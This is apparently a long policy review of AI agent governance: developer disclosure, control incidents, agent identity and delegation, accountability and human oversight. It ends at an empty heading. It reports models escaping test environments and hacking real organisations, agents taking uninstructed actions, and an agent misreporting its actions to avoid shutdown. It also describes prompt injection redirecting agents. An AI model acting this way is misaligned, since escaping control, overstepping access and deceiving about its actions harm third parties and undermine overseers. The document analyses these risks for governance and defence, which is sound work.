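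Most of this material stays with the operator. NIST and ISO want users to have documentation about a system but leave most other disclosure to the organisation, so a company can follow either text and keep its logs, test results and list of permissions private. Singapore's framework advises organisations on what to tell the users of agents. None of the logging entries in AWS's matrix concerns customers or the public.

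Some of this secrecy is justified. The log of the filter purchase contains a supplier's prices, and a list of attacks that worked on an agent would help the next attacker. But a developer could keep such details private and still disclose whether its agent has a stop button, whether it asks before paying for something, and who has tested it. A buyer needs at least these facts to decide which scope or level an agent belongs in.

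### What the developers of 30 agents disclosed

The best evidence on what developers publish is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), in which academic researchers documented 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code; five worked mainly through a web browser; and 13 were platforms on which businesses build and run agents. The researchers chose them from 95 candidates. Each agent had to be publicly available, useful for general tasks, able to act with little supervision, and prominent in some way, for example by having a developer worth at least $1 billion.

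Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in total, using documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers. At least one other person checked each entry. The researchers didn't test how the agents behave. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and 23% responded, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). The gaps are concentrated in eight fields about safety, evaluation and social impact. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 entries in those fields (56%) have no public information.

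| What the developer made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bug bounty or a policy for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| A safety or trust framework | 15 |
| Detailed traces of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

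A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a system and what risks it found. Many developers of agents build on someone else's model, and the model's card covers that model before anyone has connected it to tools, memory and a company's accounts. Staufer and colleagues point out that much of the dangerous behaviour comes from combining the model with these. The four agents with their own cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

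Developers have little reason to hide some information, such as how to stop an agent. Yet four agents that run by themselves had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some may well have one, but a customer would have to ask, or find out only when they needed to stop the agent.

HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, also offered reassurance with little detail. It reported that a security firm had penetration-tested Breeze, but did not give the method or results. It listed recognised compliance certifications as well. A buyer could learn from this that HubSpot takes data security seriously, but not how often a hostile email can redirect the agent.

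Developers disclosed less about the safety of the more autonomous kinds of agent. Information was missing from 44% of the safety entries for chat agents, which often wait for the user after each turn. The figure was 60% for browser agents, which mostly run to the end of a task once started, and 66% for business platforms, whose agents often run without anyone involved once a company has deployed them. Autonomy probably isn't the cause, because several of the chat agents come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which routinely publish system cards. Even so, buyers have less to read about the agents that need the most scrutiny. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, was among the most autonomous in the Index, and the researchers found no safety evaluation of the agent and no third-party testing.

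People who encounter an agent they didn't choose to use learn even less. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. The business platforms generally leave this disclosure to the company that deploys the agent. Only seven agents publish stable technical identifiers that websites can use to recognise them, and six identify themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signs its web requests so that a site can verify where they came from.

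University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* is harsher than the Index, though the university is behind both, and accuses developers of "withholding" evidence about safety practices. The Index shows only that the researchers looked for public evidence and didn't find it. A developer may have tested its agent thoroughly and published nothing, or may never have tested it. The Index can't show which is more common. A buyer can't tell the difference either, which is a good reason to want publication.

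The findings are also almost a year old, and agents change quickly. In the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) similarly found plenty of information about capabilities and little about safety. The criteria for inclusion changed between the two editions, so comparing them doesn't show whether disclosure is improving. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary. Their numbers make that conclusion hard to dispute, at least for basic facts such as who tested an agent.

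### When an agent escapes from a test

The Index covers products that anyone can use, but the accidents that alarmed the US government in the summer of 2026 involved models that developers were still testing. Johnson reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. Many researchers at the leading companies thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes.

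The government responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (version 1.0, October 2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency that protects US civilian networks and infrastructure. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies write that the practices may also suit organisations that deploy such agents.

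The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An incident can happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if nobody outside the organisation is harmed. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. If the procurement agent had tried to edit the contract and the software had blocked the change, the company could reasonably have recorded a near-miss.

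"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent's action. The agencies don't accept prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident, because the agent is following instructions that an attacker planted in something it read. They treat a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model the same way.

The underlying distinction is that a cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system or its information, while a control incident is defined by its source, the AI system. The two can overlap, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being instructed to. But a control incident needn't involve hacking. The agencies also mention unauthorised payments, unauthorised contact with outsiders, misuse of physical equipment and the exploitation of a weakness that a person left open by mistake.

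By these definitions, the filter purchase is a control incident if the agent edited the contract by itself, but not if it followed an instruction in the supplier's email. The money and the contract are the same in both cases, so an organisation may be unable to classify an event until it has studied the logs. It shouldn't wait for that classification before stopping the agent or warning anyone.

The distinction between an injection and an uninstructed action is useful to engineers because the remedies differ, but it matters much less to a victim. After an injection, engineers need to keep hostile text from reaching the agent or limit what the agent can do with it. After an uninstructed action, they have to work out why the agent behaved that way when no one was attacking it, and whether it would do so again.

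The gym assistant is a borderline case. Nobody told it to remove the stranger, but the definition concerns limits that the operator imposed, and the user had set no rule about other people's places. For the definition to apply, one would have to argue that he had implicitly forbidden the removal, as most people would have if asked. The stranger and the user might also disagree about whether the removal was "significant".

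### Who hears about an incident

The agencies arrange the ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Most practices in the first four stages are ways to limit what an agent can reach, monitor it reliably, keep the evidence, stop it when necessary and fix the weakness before it runs again. The three practices in the last stage each address a different audience outside the organisation.

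The agencies put affected parties first, and the practice is to "coordinate" with them. If an agent under test enters another company's customer database, that company needs to know which systems the agent reached, when, and whether the agent still has a working password. The developer's logs probably show the first two. But the victim may know things the developer doesn't, such as which records were real and who else could reach them, so a conversation would be more useful than a single notice.

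Organisations should also set up channels in advance through which affected third parties can report incidents to them. If developers missed many of the summer's escapes, as their researchers suspect, a third party's complaint may be the first sign that something is wrong, so a general customer-service address would be a bad place to receive it.

The next practice is to notify the government, which can compare reports from several developers and may notice that agents from different companies are exploiting the same weakness. It can also warn organisations that no developer has thought to contact. The practice is voluntary, so the guidance doesn't legally require developers to report, although separate laws may.

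The last practice is to share information publicly, which is separate from notifying the government. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority about a qualifying event. It describes information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for collective learning and prevention. A public account of the database break-in could leave out the victim's name and still show other developers which safeguard failed. But publishing it before the weakness was fixed would also show attackers which safeguard failed.

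The practices that apply may depend on how serious an incident is. The agencies tell organisations to set clear criteria and severity scores beforehand, and they list severity scoring among the areas for future work. For now, two developers could score the same escape differently, and one could decide it was too minor to mention. Developers have an interest in low scores. The agencies also recommend working with independent external auditors and evaluators, whose work could include checking the scores.

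### What about the victims?

In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (3 December), Parnes (2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". This complaint has considerable merit. The agencies wrote mainly for the organisation whose agent causes the damage. Since the practices are voluntary, they give the victim no right to a warning, a copy of the relevant logs or help with repairs. The organisation with the most to lose from publicity also makes the initial judgement of how bad the incident was.

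The agencies were right to address the developer first, because it can stop the agent and holds most of the evidence. They also made coordination with affected parties a separate practice. More guidance may follow, since in November NIST named evidence collection and incident information sharing among its areas for future work, but none of this currently entitles a victim to demand anything.

Victims may also struggle to recognise that an AI agent was involved, a problem that better notification by developers would only partly solve. A company that finds a strange login in its records may be unable to tell whether it came from an agent, a human intruder or an ordinary browser. Signed web requests, like those ChatGPT Agent sends, would help identify agents that behave as their developers intended, but would probably help less with an agent that has escaped from a test and is working from somebody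 else's server.

Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer who advises on data and cyber matters, observes in *Thought for the week* that many organisations have well-rehearsed plans for cyber attacks but few have updated them for AI incidents. He recommends the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), which has sections on how responsibilities differ between providers and consumers of AI, on communicating with regulators and on sharing information with the wider community. With such a plan, a company could at least decide beforehand who should contact an AI developer about a suspicious login, though the developer would still need to have someone available to respond.

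## Who is answerable for what an agent does?

With a good incident plan, staff know whom to call, but that is harder to work out when agents from more than one company contributed to the damage. Suppose a clerk asks the procurement agent to tidy the list of suppliers. The procurement agent passes part of the job to a matching agent, which another software company sells for finding duplicate records. The matching agent finds two paint firms with nearly the same name, merges their records and keeps only one bank account. In the next payment run, $18,000 that the company owes to one firm goes to the other.

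There was no attack, and everyone involved has an excuse. The clerk only asked for a tidy list. The head of purchasing, who owns the procurement agent, didn't know it would bring in another company's agent. The matching agent's vendor can point out that its customer let the agent change bank details. The developer of the matching agent's model has never seen the list.

The unpaid firm needs to know who made the change and who has to put it right, and the answers may differ. Engineers are working on how to identify who made it, mostly by giving agents their own identities. Singapore's framework focuses more on who has to put it right.

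### When the agent borrows the clerk's name

In many companies, the records would show the clerk as responsible. The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it an employee's password or access token, which is data that software presents to a system to gain entry. If the agent uses the clerk's, the supplier database lists her as the person who made the merger. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a post on a security blog, gives a similar example in which a hostile web page tricks an agent into exporting a customer list at 2 a.m. Every log shows a real employee running a legitimate export.

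NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026, reports that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials, and warns that this creates "accountability gaps". Suppose an agent has a clerk's credentials and some records are merged under her name. Neither she nor her employer can prove whether she or the agent did it. They lack non-repudiation, which means evidence strong enough that whoever did something can't credibly deny it later. An agent that runs on an employee's computer under her user account causes the same problem, even if nobody gave it a password.

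The problem is harder for consumer services, because a business has little control over the agents its customers use. If a customer shares a login with an agent, the business may be unable to tell which of them is using the account, for example when a gym receives a booking online. NIST notes that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, is looking at credentials for agents that are tied to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage. People will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy to use.

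### NIST's answer

NIST's plan for fixing this began with its concept paper of February 2026. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose a project to show how existing identity standards can work for agents. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence would build examples from commercial products and publish a practice guide. The proposal relies on three ideas from ordinary computer security:

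- Authentication establishes who is asking. The procurement agent would prove that it is the procurement agent, using a credential that belongs to it and not to the clerk.
- Authorisation settles what the asker may do. The database might let the procurement agent correct a supplier's address but not its bank account.
- Delegation is the lending of authority. The clerk may edit supplier records, and she lends the agent that right for one job.

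Booth and colleagues want organisations to link each action to the agent that took it, and the agent to a particular user. They ask how to make the records tamper-proof and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation. They also want to track where an agent's instructions and data came from. In the paint firms' case, this tracking could show whether two similar records or a forged email led to the merger.

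Much of the technology for recording both an agent and the person it acts for already exists. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets someone give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Darinor points to an OAuth extension called token exchange, published in January 2020, which can put two identities in one token. The `sub` field identifies the person who delegated the authority, and the `act` field identifies whoever is acting for that person. The database could then record "procurement agent, for the clerk" instead of only the clerk.

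In its August post, NIST calls for organisations to treat agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and access rights, all tied to the user or system that operates each agent. The credentials should also expire quickly. Many tokens can be used by anyone who finds them, and people leave them in configuration files and logs. A newer method ties a token to a secret key, so a thief needs both. On 15 September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

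NIST had promised that its next blog post would cover principles for designing such systems. That post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October. Like the August post, it is not a standard, so no one can certify a product against it.

In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and what information it must include. An employee is still the same person after a training course, but it is less clear that the procurement agent is still the same agent after its supplier replaces the model. If the identity doesn't record the model version, an investigator could examine a different system from the one that ran that night. Booth and colleagues also ask how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

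Practice is well behind these plans. In comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains identity standards, described a mismatch between the detailed answers that users and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place. The US government also has no unified system across agencies for identifying AI agents, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

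### Why the matching agent is the hard part

So far the proposal covers a clerk and one agent. When the procurement agent passes the work on, three things become harder.

The database needs a record of the whole chain. The token-exchange standard lets a token list earlier actors inside the entry for the current one. But it requires the receiving system to treat those earlier actors as information only, and to decide on access from the token's main contents and the current actor. The company could therefore see afterwards that the procurement agent had delegated to the matching agent, but a system that follows the standard wouldn't refuse the request on that ground. Darinor calls this a delegation chain "nobody enforces yet".

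Authority should also narrow as it is delegated from one person or agent to the next. The clerk may change anything in a supplier's record, but the matching agent only needs to read names and addresses and suggest duplicates. NIST mentions two specifications that could help. Rich Authorization Requests lets software request a narrow permission, such as changing an address, instead of general editing rights. Transaction Tokens, which is still in development, carries the details of an authorisation through a chain of people and agents so that each receives no more authority than it needs. With either specification, the company must still work out what access an agent needs for a task that the procurement agent created overnight.

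Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* observes that the mechanisms work differently when delegation crosses an organisational boundary. The procurement company can check its own agent through its own identity system, but it depends on the vendor to vouch for the matching agent's identity and to produce whatever that agent recorded on the vendor's servers.

Booth and colleagues limit their first effort to agents within an enterprise, where the owner has more control, and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. A vendor under contract isn't exactly an untrusted source, so it's unclear whether the matching agent is excluded. Starting with the easier case is reasonable, but the paper doesn't discuss chains of agents. A company that implemented everything in it could still be unable to trace actions past the point where its own agent called someone else's.

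NHIMG's *NIST AI Agent Identity Standards Are Redefining Enterprise Governance* describes the same gap: current methods support one actor working for another, but identity, accountability and the limits of authority can all fragment once agent A delegates to B and B calls C. It recommends an explicit policy for chained actions, which is good advice partly because it needs no new standard. The procurement company could forbid its agent to pass on any right to change payment details and have the database enforce the rule.

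The company would be able to show quite different things about the paint firms depending on how far it had got:

| Arrangement | Who appears in the database's records | What the company could show |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents use the clerk's login | The clerk | Something with her access merged the firms |
| The procurement agent has its own identity, but lends its token to the matching agent | The procurement agent, for the clerk | She didn't do it by hand; the vendor's part is invisible |
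| Each agent has an identity, and the token lists the chain | The matching agent, through the procurement agent, for the clerk | Whose agent made the change and how it got access |
| The same, with less authority at each step | The matching agent, with its request refused | An attempt to change a bank account, and no lost payment |

The second arrangement may be the most misleading, because its records look modern but point to the wrong agent. Only the fourth would have protected the paint firm.

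Standards groups are still working on the third and fourth. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that a recent San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, included a session on delegation and on tracing what agents do. The session was a "Birds of a Feather", where participants usually discuss whether a problem deserves a working group, so a finished standard is probably some way off.

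### What a perfect record would leave open

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the identity layer now being built for agents will establish who an agent is but not whether it should be given access. A reader commenting on NIST's August post made the related point that work can drift away from what a person originally authorised even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. In the paint firms' case, for example, the clerk was allowed to edit the list, the procurement agent was allowed to get help, and the matching agent was allowed to merge duplicates. Together, these permitted steps redirected a payment, which nobody had authorised.

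It therefore matters that the record includes what the clerk asked for. Two industry coalitions told NIST that organisations must be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility, which requires clearly distinguishing human intent from agent execution (Kotz, *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). If the record contains only a token with the clerk's name in it, she looks like the person who ordered the merger, whereas a record of her words ("tidy the list") gives her a fair defence.

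Flanagan also asks how identifying agents affects the people they act for. A token that lists the whole chain could expose which employee started each job to the vendor, and possibly to the vendor's own suppliers. A reference number that only the employer can match to a name would serve an investigation nearly as well.

### Singapore's four dimensions

Singapore's IMDA starts from the organisation that deploys the agent. Its framework, issued in January 2026 and updated in May, is voluntary, although Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an entry in a database of government measures, files it as a "design requirement". It has four dimensions, and each would have given the procurement company something to do before the clerk typed her request:

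- *Assess and bound the risks upfront.* The company considers whether a task suits an agent at all, given the data involved, how much freedom the agent has and whether anyone can reverse its actions. It then limits the agent's tools and access. Merging records is hard to reverse once money has moved.
- *Make humans meaningfully accountable.* The company allocates responsibilities among its staff and its suppliers, and decides at which points a person must approve an action. A change of bank details is an obvious candidate.
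- *Implement technical controls and processes.* The company tests the agent before release, introduces it gradually and monitors it afterwards. A test should cover the procurement agent and the matching agent together, since each might behave well alone.
- *Enable end-user responsibility.* The company tells users what the agent can do and trains those who rely on it in their work.

Under the first of these headings, IMDA wants each agent to have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent wider permissions than their own. That rule wouldn't have protected the paint firm, because the clerk was allowed to change bank details and so could give the agent the same permission. Her own permissions are too loose a limit when the agent's job needs only a fraction of them.

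### Duties inside the company and outside it

IMDA distinguishes four groups within an organisation. Senior decision-makers set the agents' goals and permitted uses. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. The cyber security team sets and tests the baseline of protection. Users follow the organisation's rules and use the agents responsibly.

In the worked chain, this division spreads responsibility for the failure across several groups. Management allowed agents to work on payment data. The product team connected the procurement agent to an outside service, and the security team didn't notice that the request would carry the clerk's full rights. The clerk gave a vague instruction, which is the least of these faults. This account is more useful than blaming the agent, because each group could change something by next week. But it also makes it easy for each group to blame another,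 so one person still has to be in charge overall.

IMDA relies mainly on contracts to deal with suppliers. The deploying organisation should agree terms on matters such as security, performance and data protection with the companies that provide its models and agents, and keep its own controls over any agent it buys. For the matching agent, sensible terms would cover notice of model changes, access to the vendor's logs after an incident and the cost of a wrong merger. A large bank can probably get such terms, but a small manufacturer that buys a subscription online will mostly have to accept what the vendor offers. Its better protection is to give the agent less access.

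IMDA advises informing two kinds of user differently. People who deal with an agent from outside, such as customers who write to a service desk, should be told that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do with their data and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Others use agents as part of their own work. For them, the focus should be on training and education, as Bird & Bird (2026) explain in a commentary on the January version. The clerk belongs to this second group, and an hour's training might have taught her to write "list possible duplicates, change nothing".

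The paint firm belongs to neither group. It never used an agent and had no reason to suspect that one was editing its records, so advice about users doesn't apply to it. The same is true of the stranger in the gym queue.

### The case studies added in May

The May version shows how companies have applied the advice. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too readily) among the problems the new material covers. The contributors include PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026).

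Workday's study of its recruitment agents illustrates the advice on users. Its notices, factsheets and explanations all go to the staff who work with the agents, the people IMDA wants organisations to train. If the vendor of the matching agent had supplied a similar factsheet, the clerk or the product team could have read that the agent merges records without asking. But someone would have had to pass the factsheet to the clerk, who had no direct dealings with the matching agent and may not have known that it existed. In a chain of agents, a warning can therefore fail to reach the person who needs it.

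Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* explains that the additions are meant to help organisations copy what others have done. One of the firm's lawyers contributed some of them, so the firm is not a neutral source. IMDA invites companies to submit case studies and thanks contributors by name, which gives firms a reason to send in their successes. The studies are therefore good evidence that large companies with legal departments can follow the advice, but they reveal little about how often it fails.

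### Five roles in the AICM

The AICM's five roles divide the work by type of company. Applied to the matching agent, they look like this:

| AICM role | In the worked chain | What it might have done differently |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Developer of the model inside the matching agent | Tested how the model handles near-identical names |
| Cloud service provider | Owner of the servers it runs on | Very little in this case |
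| Orchestrated service provider | Whoever runs the layer that connects the model to tools and data | Prevented the clerk's full rights from travelling with the request |
| Application provider | Vendor of the matching agent | Flagged any merger that involves two bank accounts |
| AI customer | The procurement company | Kept bank details out of any agent's reach |

The AICM is more precise than Singapore's framework about suppliers. A buyer can go through the AICM's controls and ask which ones the vendor handles, whereas IMDA advises putting responsibilities in a contract but leaves the buyer to work out what they are. Singapore's framework is better on how responsibility is divided within the customer's organization. The AICM treats the procurement company mainly as one party with one set of duties, so it doesn't help decide whether the product team or the head of purchasing is answerable.

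Both work best when services are stacked, with a model at the bottom, an application above it and a customer at the top. Agents that call each other fit less well. The procurement agent and the matching agent each have their own model, cloud and application provider, so there are two stacks with a request passing between them. The company is the customer of both. If it assembled the procurement agent itself, it is also an application provider, and perhaps an orchestrator, with the duties of those roles too.

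The division of duties could break down completely if an agent were free to choose which services it calls. If the procurement agent had picked the matching agent from an online directory that night, no employee would have read the vendor's terms or asked for its audit report. Until someone works out how to allocate duties in that situation, a company would do well to let its agents call only services that a person has already approved.

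### Does it help to name one person?

Suppose the company followed the advice and named the head of purchasing as the person accountable for the procurement agent. He had never heard of either paint firm and was asleep when the matching agent merged them. Holding him accountable for that may seem pointless or unfair.

This helps the paint firm, which now has someone to ring who can restore the records and order a second payment, whether or not he could have foreseen the mistake. He can owe the firm an explanation without being guilty of anything. Whether the law would make his company, the vendor or anyone else pay for the loss is a separate matter.

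Naming him can also help prevent mistakes. Anyone who has looked after a supplier list could predict that a tidying job will sooner or later merge two different firms, even if nobody could have predicted that it would be these two. Many surprises from agents are probably new instances of familiar mistakes like this one. If he knows that he will have to explain the next one, he has a reason to block the agent's access to bank details. He also needs the authority to restrict or stop the agent, because without it he is accountable in name only.

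The arrangement is much weaker if he couldn't see the cause. The vendor might have replaced the model without telling anyone, and a matching agent that had handled thousands of records correctly might then have started merging them on weaker evidence. Disciplining the head of purchasing would do nothing about the vendor, and his successor would sensibly refuse to own an agent or insist on approving everything it did. He can fairly answer for the access he allowed and the contract he signed. The vendor should answer for the model, and the company as a whole should answer to the paint firm, so that the firm doesn't have to wait while the other two settle who was at fault.

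Better identity records could make the unfairness worse. NIST, like AWS, worries about people approving actions by reflex, which undermines the accountability that approvals are meant to provide. Suppose the head of purchasing had approved the job the evening before, on a screen that read "merge 214 duplicate suppliers". A tamper-proof record would prove that he clicked, but to judge him fairly, an investigator would also need to know whether the screen showed anything about the bank accounts.

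## What does human oversight mean when nobody approves each step?

When the head of purchasing approved 214 mergers with one click, he oversaw the job without looking at the individual mergers. If the agent had never asked for his approval, he could still have overseen it by limiting what it could change, watching it work or checking the list the next morning. As agents become more autonomous, human oversight shifts from the moment of action to the time before and after it.

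### From approving to auditing

The frameworks' advice on oversight comes down to five jobs for a person. For an agent that restocks a workshop, they look like this:

| The person's job | When | In the workshop | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Before each order | A clerk approves every purchase | She reads and understands each request |
| Approve a plan | Once, before the work starts | She approves a list of 40 orders | The plan covers whatever the agent runs into |
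| Set limits and handle exceptions | Beforehand, then whenever the agent reaches a limit | Orders above $10,000 come to her | Somebody foresaw which cases should be exceptions |
| Monitor | While the agent works | She watches the orders and can stop them | She notices a problem before the harm is done |
| Audit | Afterwards | She reads last night's log | The log is complete and the company can repair the damage |

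*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop" from one "on the loop", who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

Products combine these jobs. Devin, a coding agent, asks its user to approve a plan and later to review the finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). OpenAI's Codex can work freely inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and asks the user only when an action would reach outside it.

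In its June addendum on agents for government bodies, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) expects authorised staff to be able to watch an agent in real time, adjust its actions, and pause or stop it. Those powers help only while somebody is watching, so a government body that runs an agent overnight needs either a night shift or limits tight enough that nobody has to watch.

### Does oversight shrink or shift?

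AWS argues in its Security Blog post on the scoping matrix that human oversight "simply shifts focus" as agents gain autonomy, rather than shrinking. People start and approve more of the work at Scopes 1 and 2. At Scopes 3 and 4, they have to do much more auditing and validation and build more complex safeguards. For instance, they might compare the agent's behaviour with a baseline or regularly test whether it still pursues the original objective.

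This seems right as an account of the work that needs doing, because an agent that never asks for permission leaves far more to check than one that waits for it. But an audit can only find a payment that approval could have stopped, so even a perfect audit would have left the paint firm waiting for its $18,000.

There is little sign that people do what AWS recommends. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found no sign that those who gave their agents more autonomy made up for it with closer checks or more safeguards. The study compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with approval habits for seven kinds of action, and in 48 of the 77 pairs, more autonomy went with more approval without close review. None of the 110 comparisons between autonomy and safeguards was statistically significant. Only 20% of the developers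 said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

These are individuals reporting their own habits, and a bank with an audit department may do better. Some evidence also supports AWS's position. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. The Decoder, also using Anthropic's data, reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more autonomy but don't intervene much more often. So some oversight does move from approving to monitoring, but probably more of it disappears.

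AWS later described a more deliberate route. A company records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what then happened. If the three keep agreeing, the company replaces prior approval with review afterwards, and eventually gives the agent full autonomy for that type of operation only. This is sensible if somebody actually does the review. Review also takes more than a log, as *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) shows in three user studies of how people verify an agent's work from a record of its steps. One difficulty was that users' idea of a correct result was subjective and changed along the way.

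### What the six agencies ask for

In their guidance of 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies are much less ready to give up prior approval. They sort the risks of agents into five categories:

- **Privilege:** The agent has more access than its job needs. The agencies' own example is the procurement agent whose access an attacker inherits.
- **Design and configuration:** The builders set the system up insecurely. In the agencies' example, a customer-support agent relies on permission decisions stored at start-up. An attacker who takes over an outside scheduling component uses those old decisions to reach account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
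- **Behaviour:** The agent does something its owner didn't intend. An agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. The category also includes deception, such as an agent misreporting its actions to avoid a shutdown.
- **Structure:** Connected agents spread and amplify faults. One agent invents an answer, the next accepts it as true, and a small flaw in how they pass work along can exhaust the system's resources.
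- **Accountability:** Nobody can work out what caused an action. Agents start side tasks and create other agents that operators may not see, the logs are long and repetitive, and the same prompt can lead to a different action next time.

The agencies mostly use "accountability" to mean tracing what caused a problem, which is narrower than deciding who has to remedy it. However, they do tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies.

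Their remedy starts with using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should begin with a small, clearly defined job, add access and independence in stages, and use continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or reduce them. The design should also prevent an agent with permission for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself.

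System designers or operators must decide which actions need human approval, and must not leave that decision to the agent. A person must approve any high-impact action before it happens. The agencies suggest checkpoints for system resets, connections out of the network and the deletion of critical records. The system must hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Organisations should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility to decide what else needs a checkpoint.

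An agent assigned only low-risk tasks can still need human oversight, because a low-risk task can include a high-impact step. For example, an agent tidying a list of suppliers might change a supplier's bank account details.

The agencies concede that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and they don't say how many approvals one person can handle. To help, they propose requiring several agents to agree on an action with moderate stakes, and a person to approve as well when the stakes are high.

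### How far the cloud providers go

The providers agree with much of this. AWS also wants a person to make the final decision when an agent could change high-value live data, start a financial transaction or send sensitive information outside the company.

The agencies and AWS differ on what an agent should do when it is unsure. The agencies want it to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, while AWS's Scope 3 agent may ask for guidance but can carry on without an answer. Suppose the matching agent can't tell at 3 a.m. whether two paint firms are the same business. It would wait a few hours until morning under the agencies' rule, but might merge their records under AWS's description.

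The AWS Security Blog post also describes controls for Scope 4 agents, which start their own work and run continuously. These controls include software that detects anomalies and responds to them automatically, a human override that the agent can't tamper with, and a mechanism that halts operations when confidence drops. The agencies want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature, and they don't describe an end state like Scope 4.

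AWS's list is useful because some companies will run such agents whatever the agencies advise. But AWS gives no test results for these controls, and listing them can make full autonomy look like established practice. The agencies' main recommendation, meanwhile, does not cover companies that already use agents for more than low-risk work. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, but with agents limited to lower-risk uses at first and a way to halt them and reverse their actions.

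Google's position is closer to the agencies' on approval. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, set out three principles:

- Every agent has well-defined human controllers. The system must be able to tell their instructions from other text, such as an email the agent reads, and must get explicit confirmation before critical or irreversible actions.
- The agent's powers have limits that fit its purpose and its current task. An agent that is helping with creative writing shouldn't be able to delete files at that moment, even if it may do so for other tasks. Users can inspect and revoke its authority.
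- People can observe the agent's actions and, where feasible, its planning. Developers label each action, for example as one that only reads data or one that changes something.

A human controller may not understand the work an agent is doing. Google Cloud advises companies to split a job among several agents when one agent's tasks become too complex for a person to oversee. This makes each part easier to check, but the connections between the parts become harder to check. The paint firm's loss, for example, arose from the interaction between two agents with simple jobs.

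### Which kind of oversight would have caught the gym agent?

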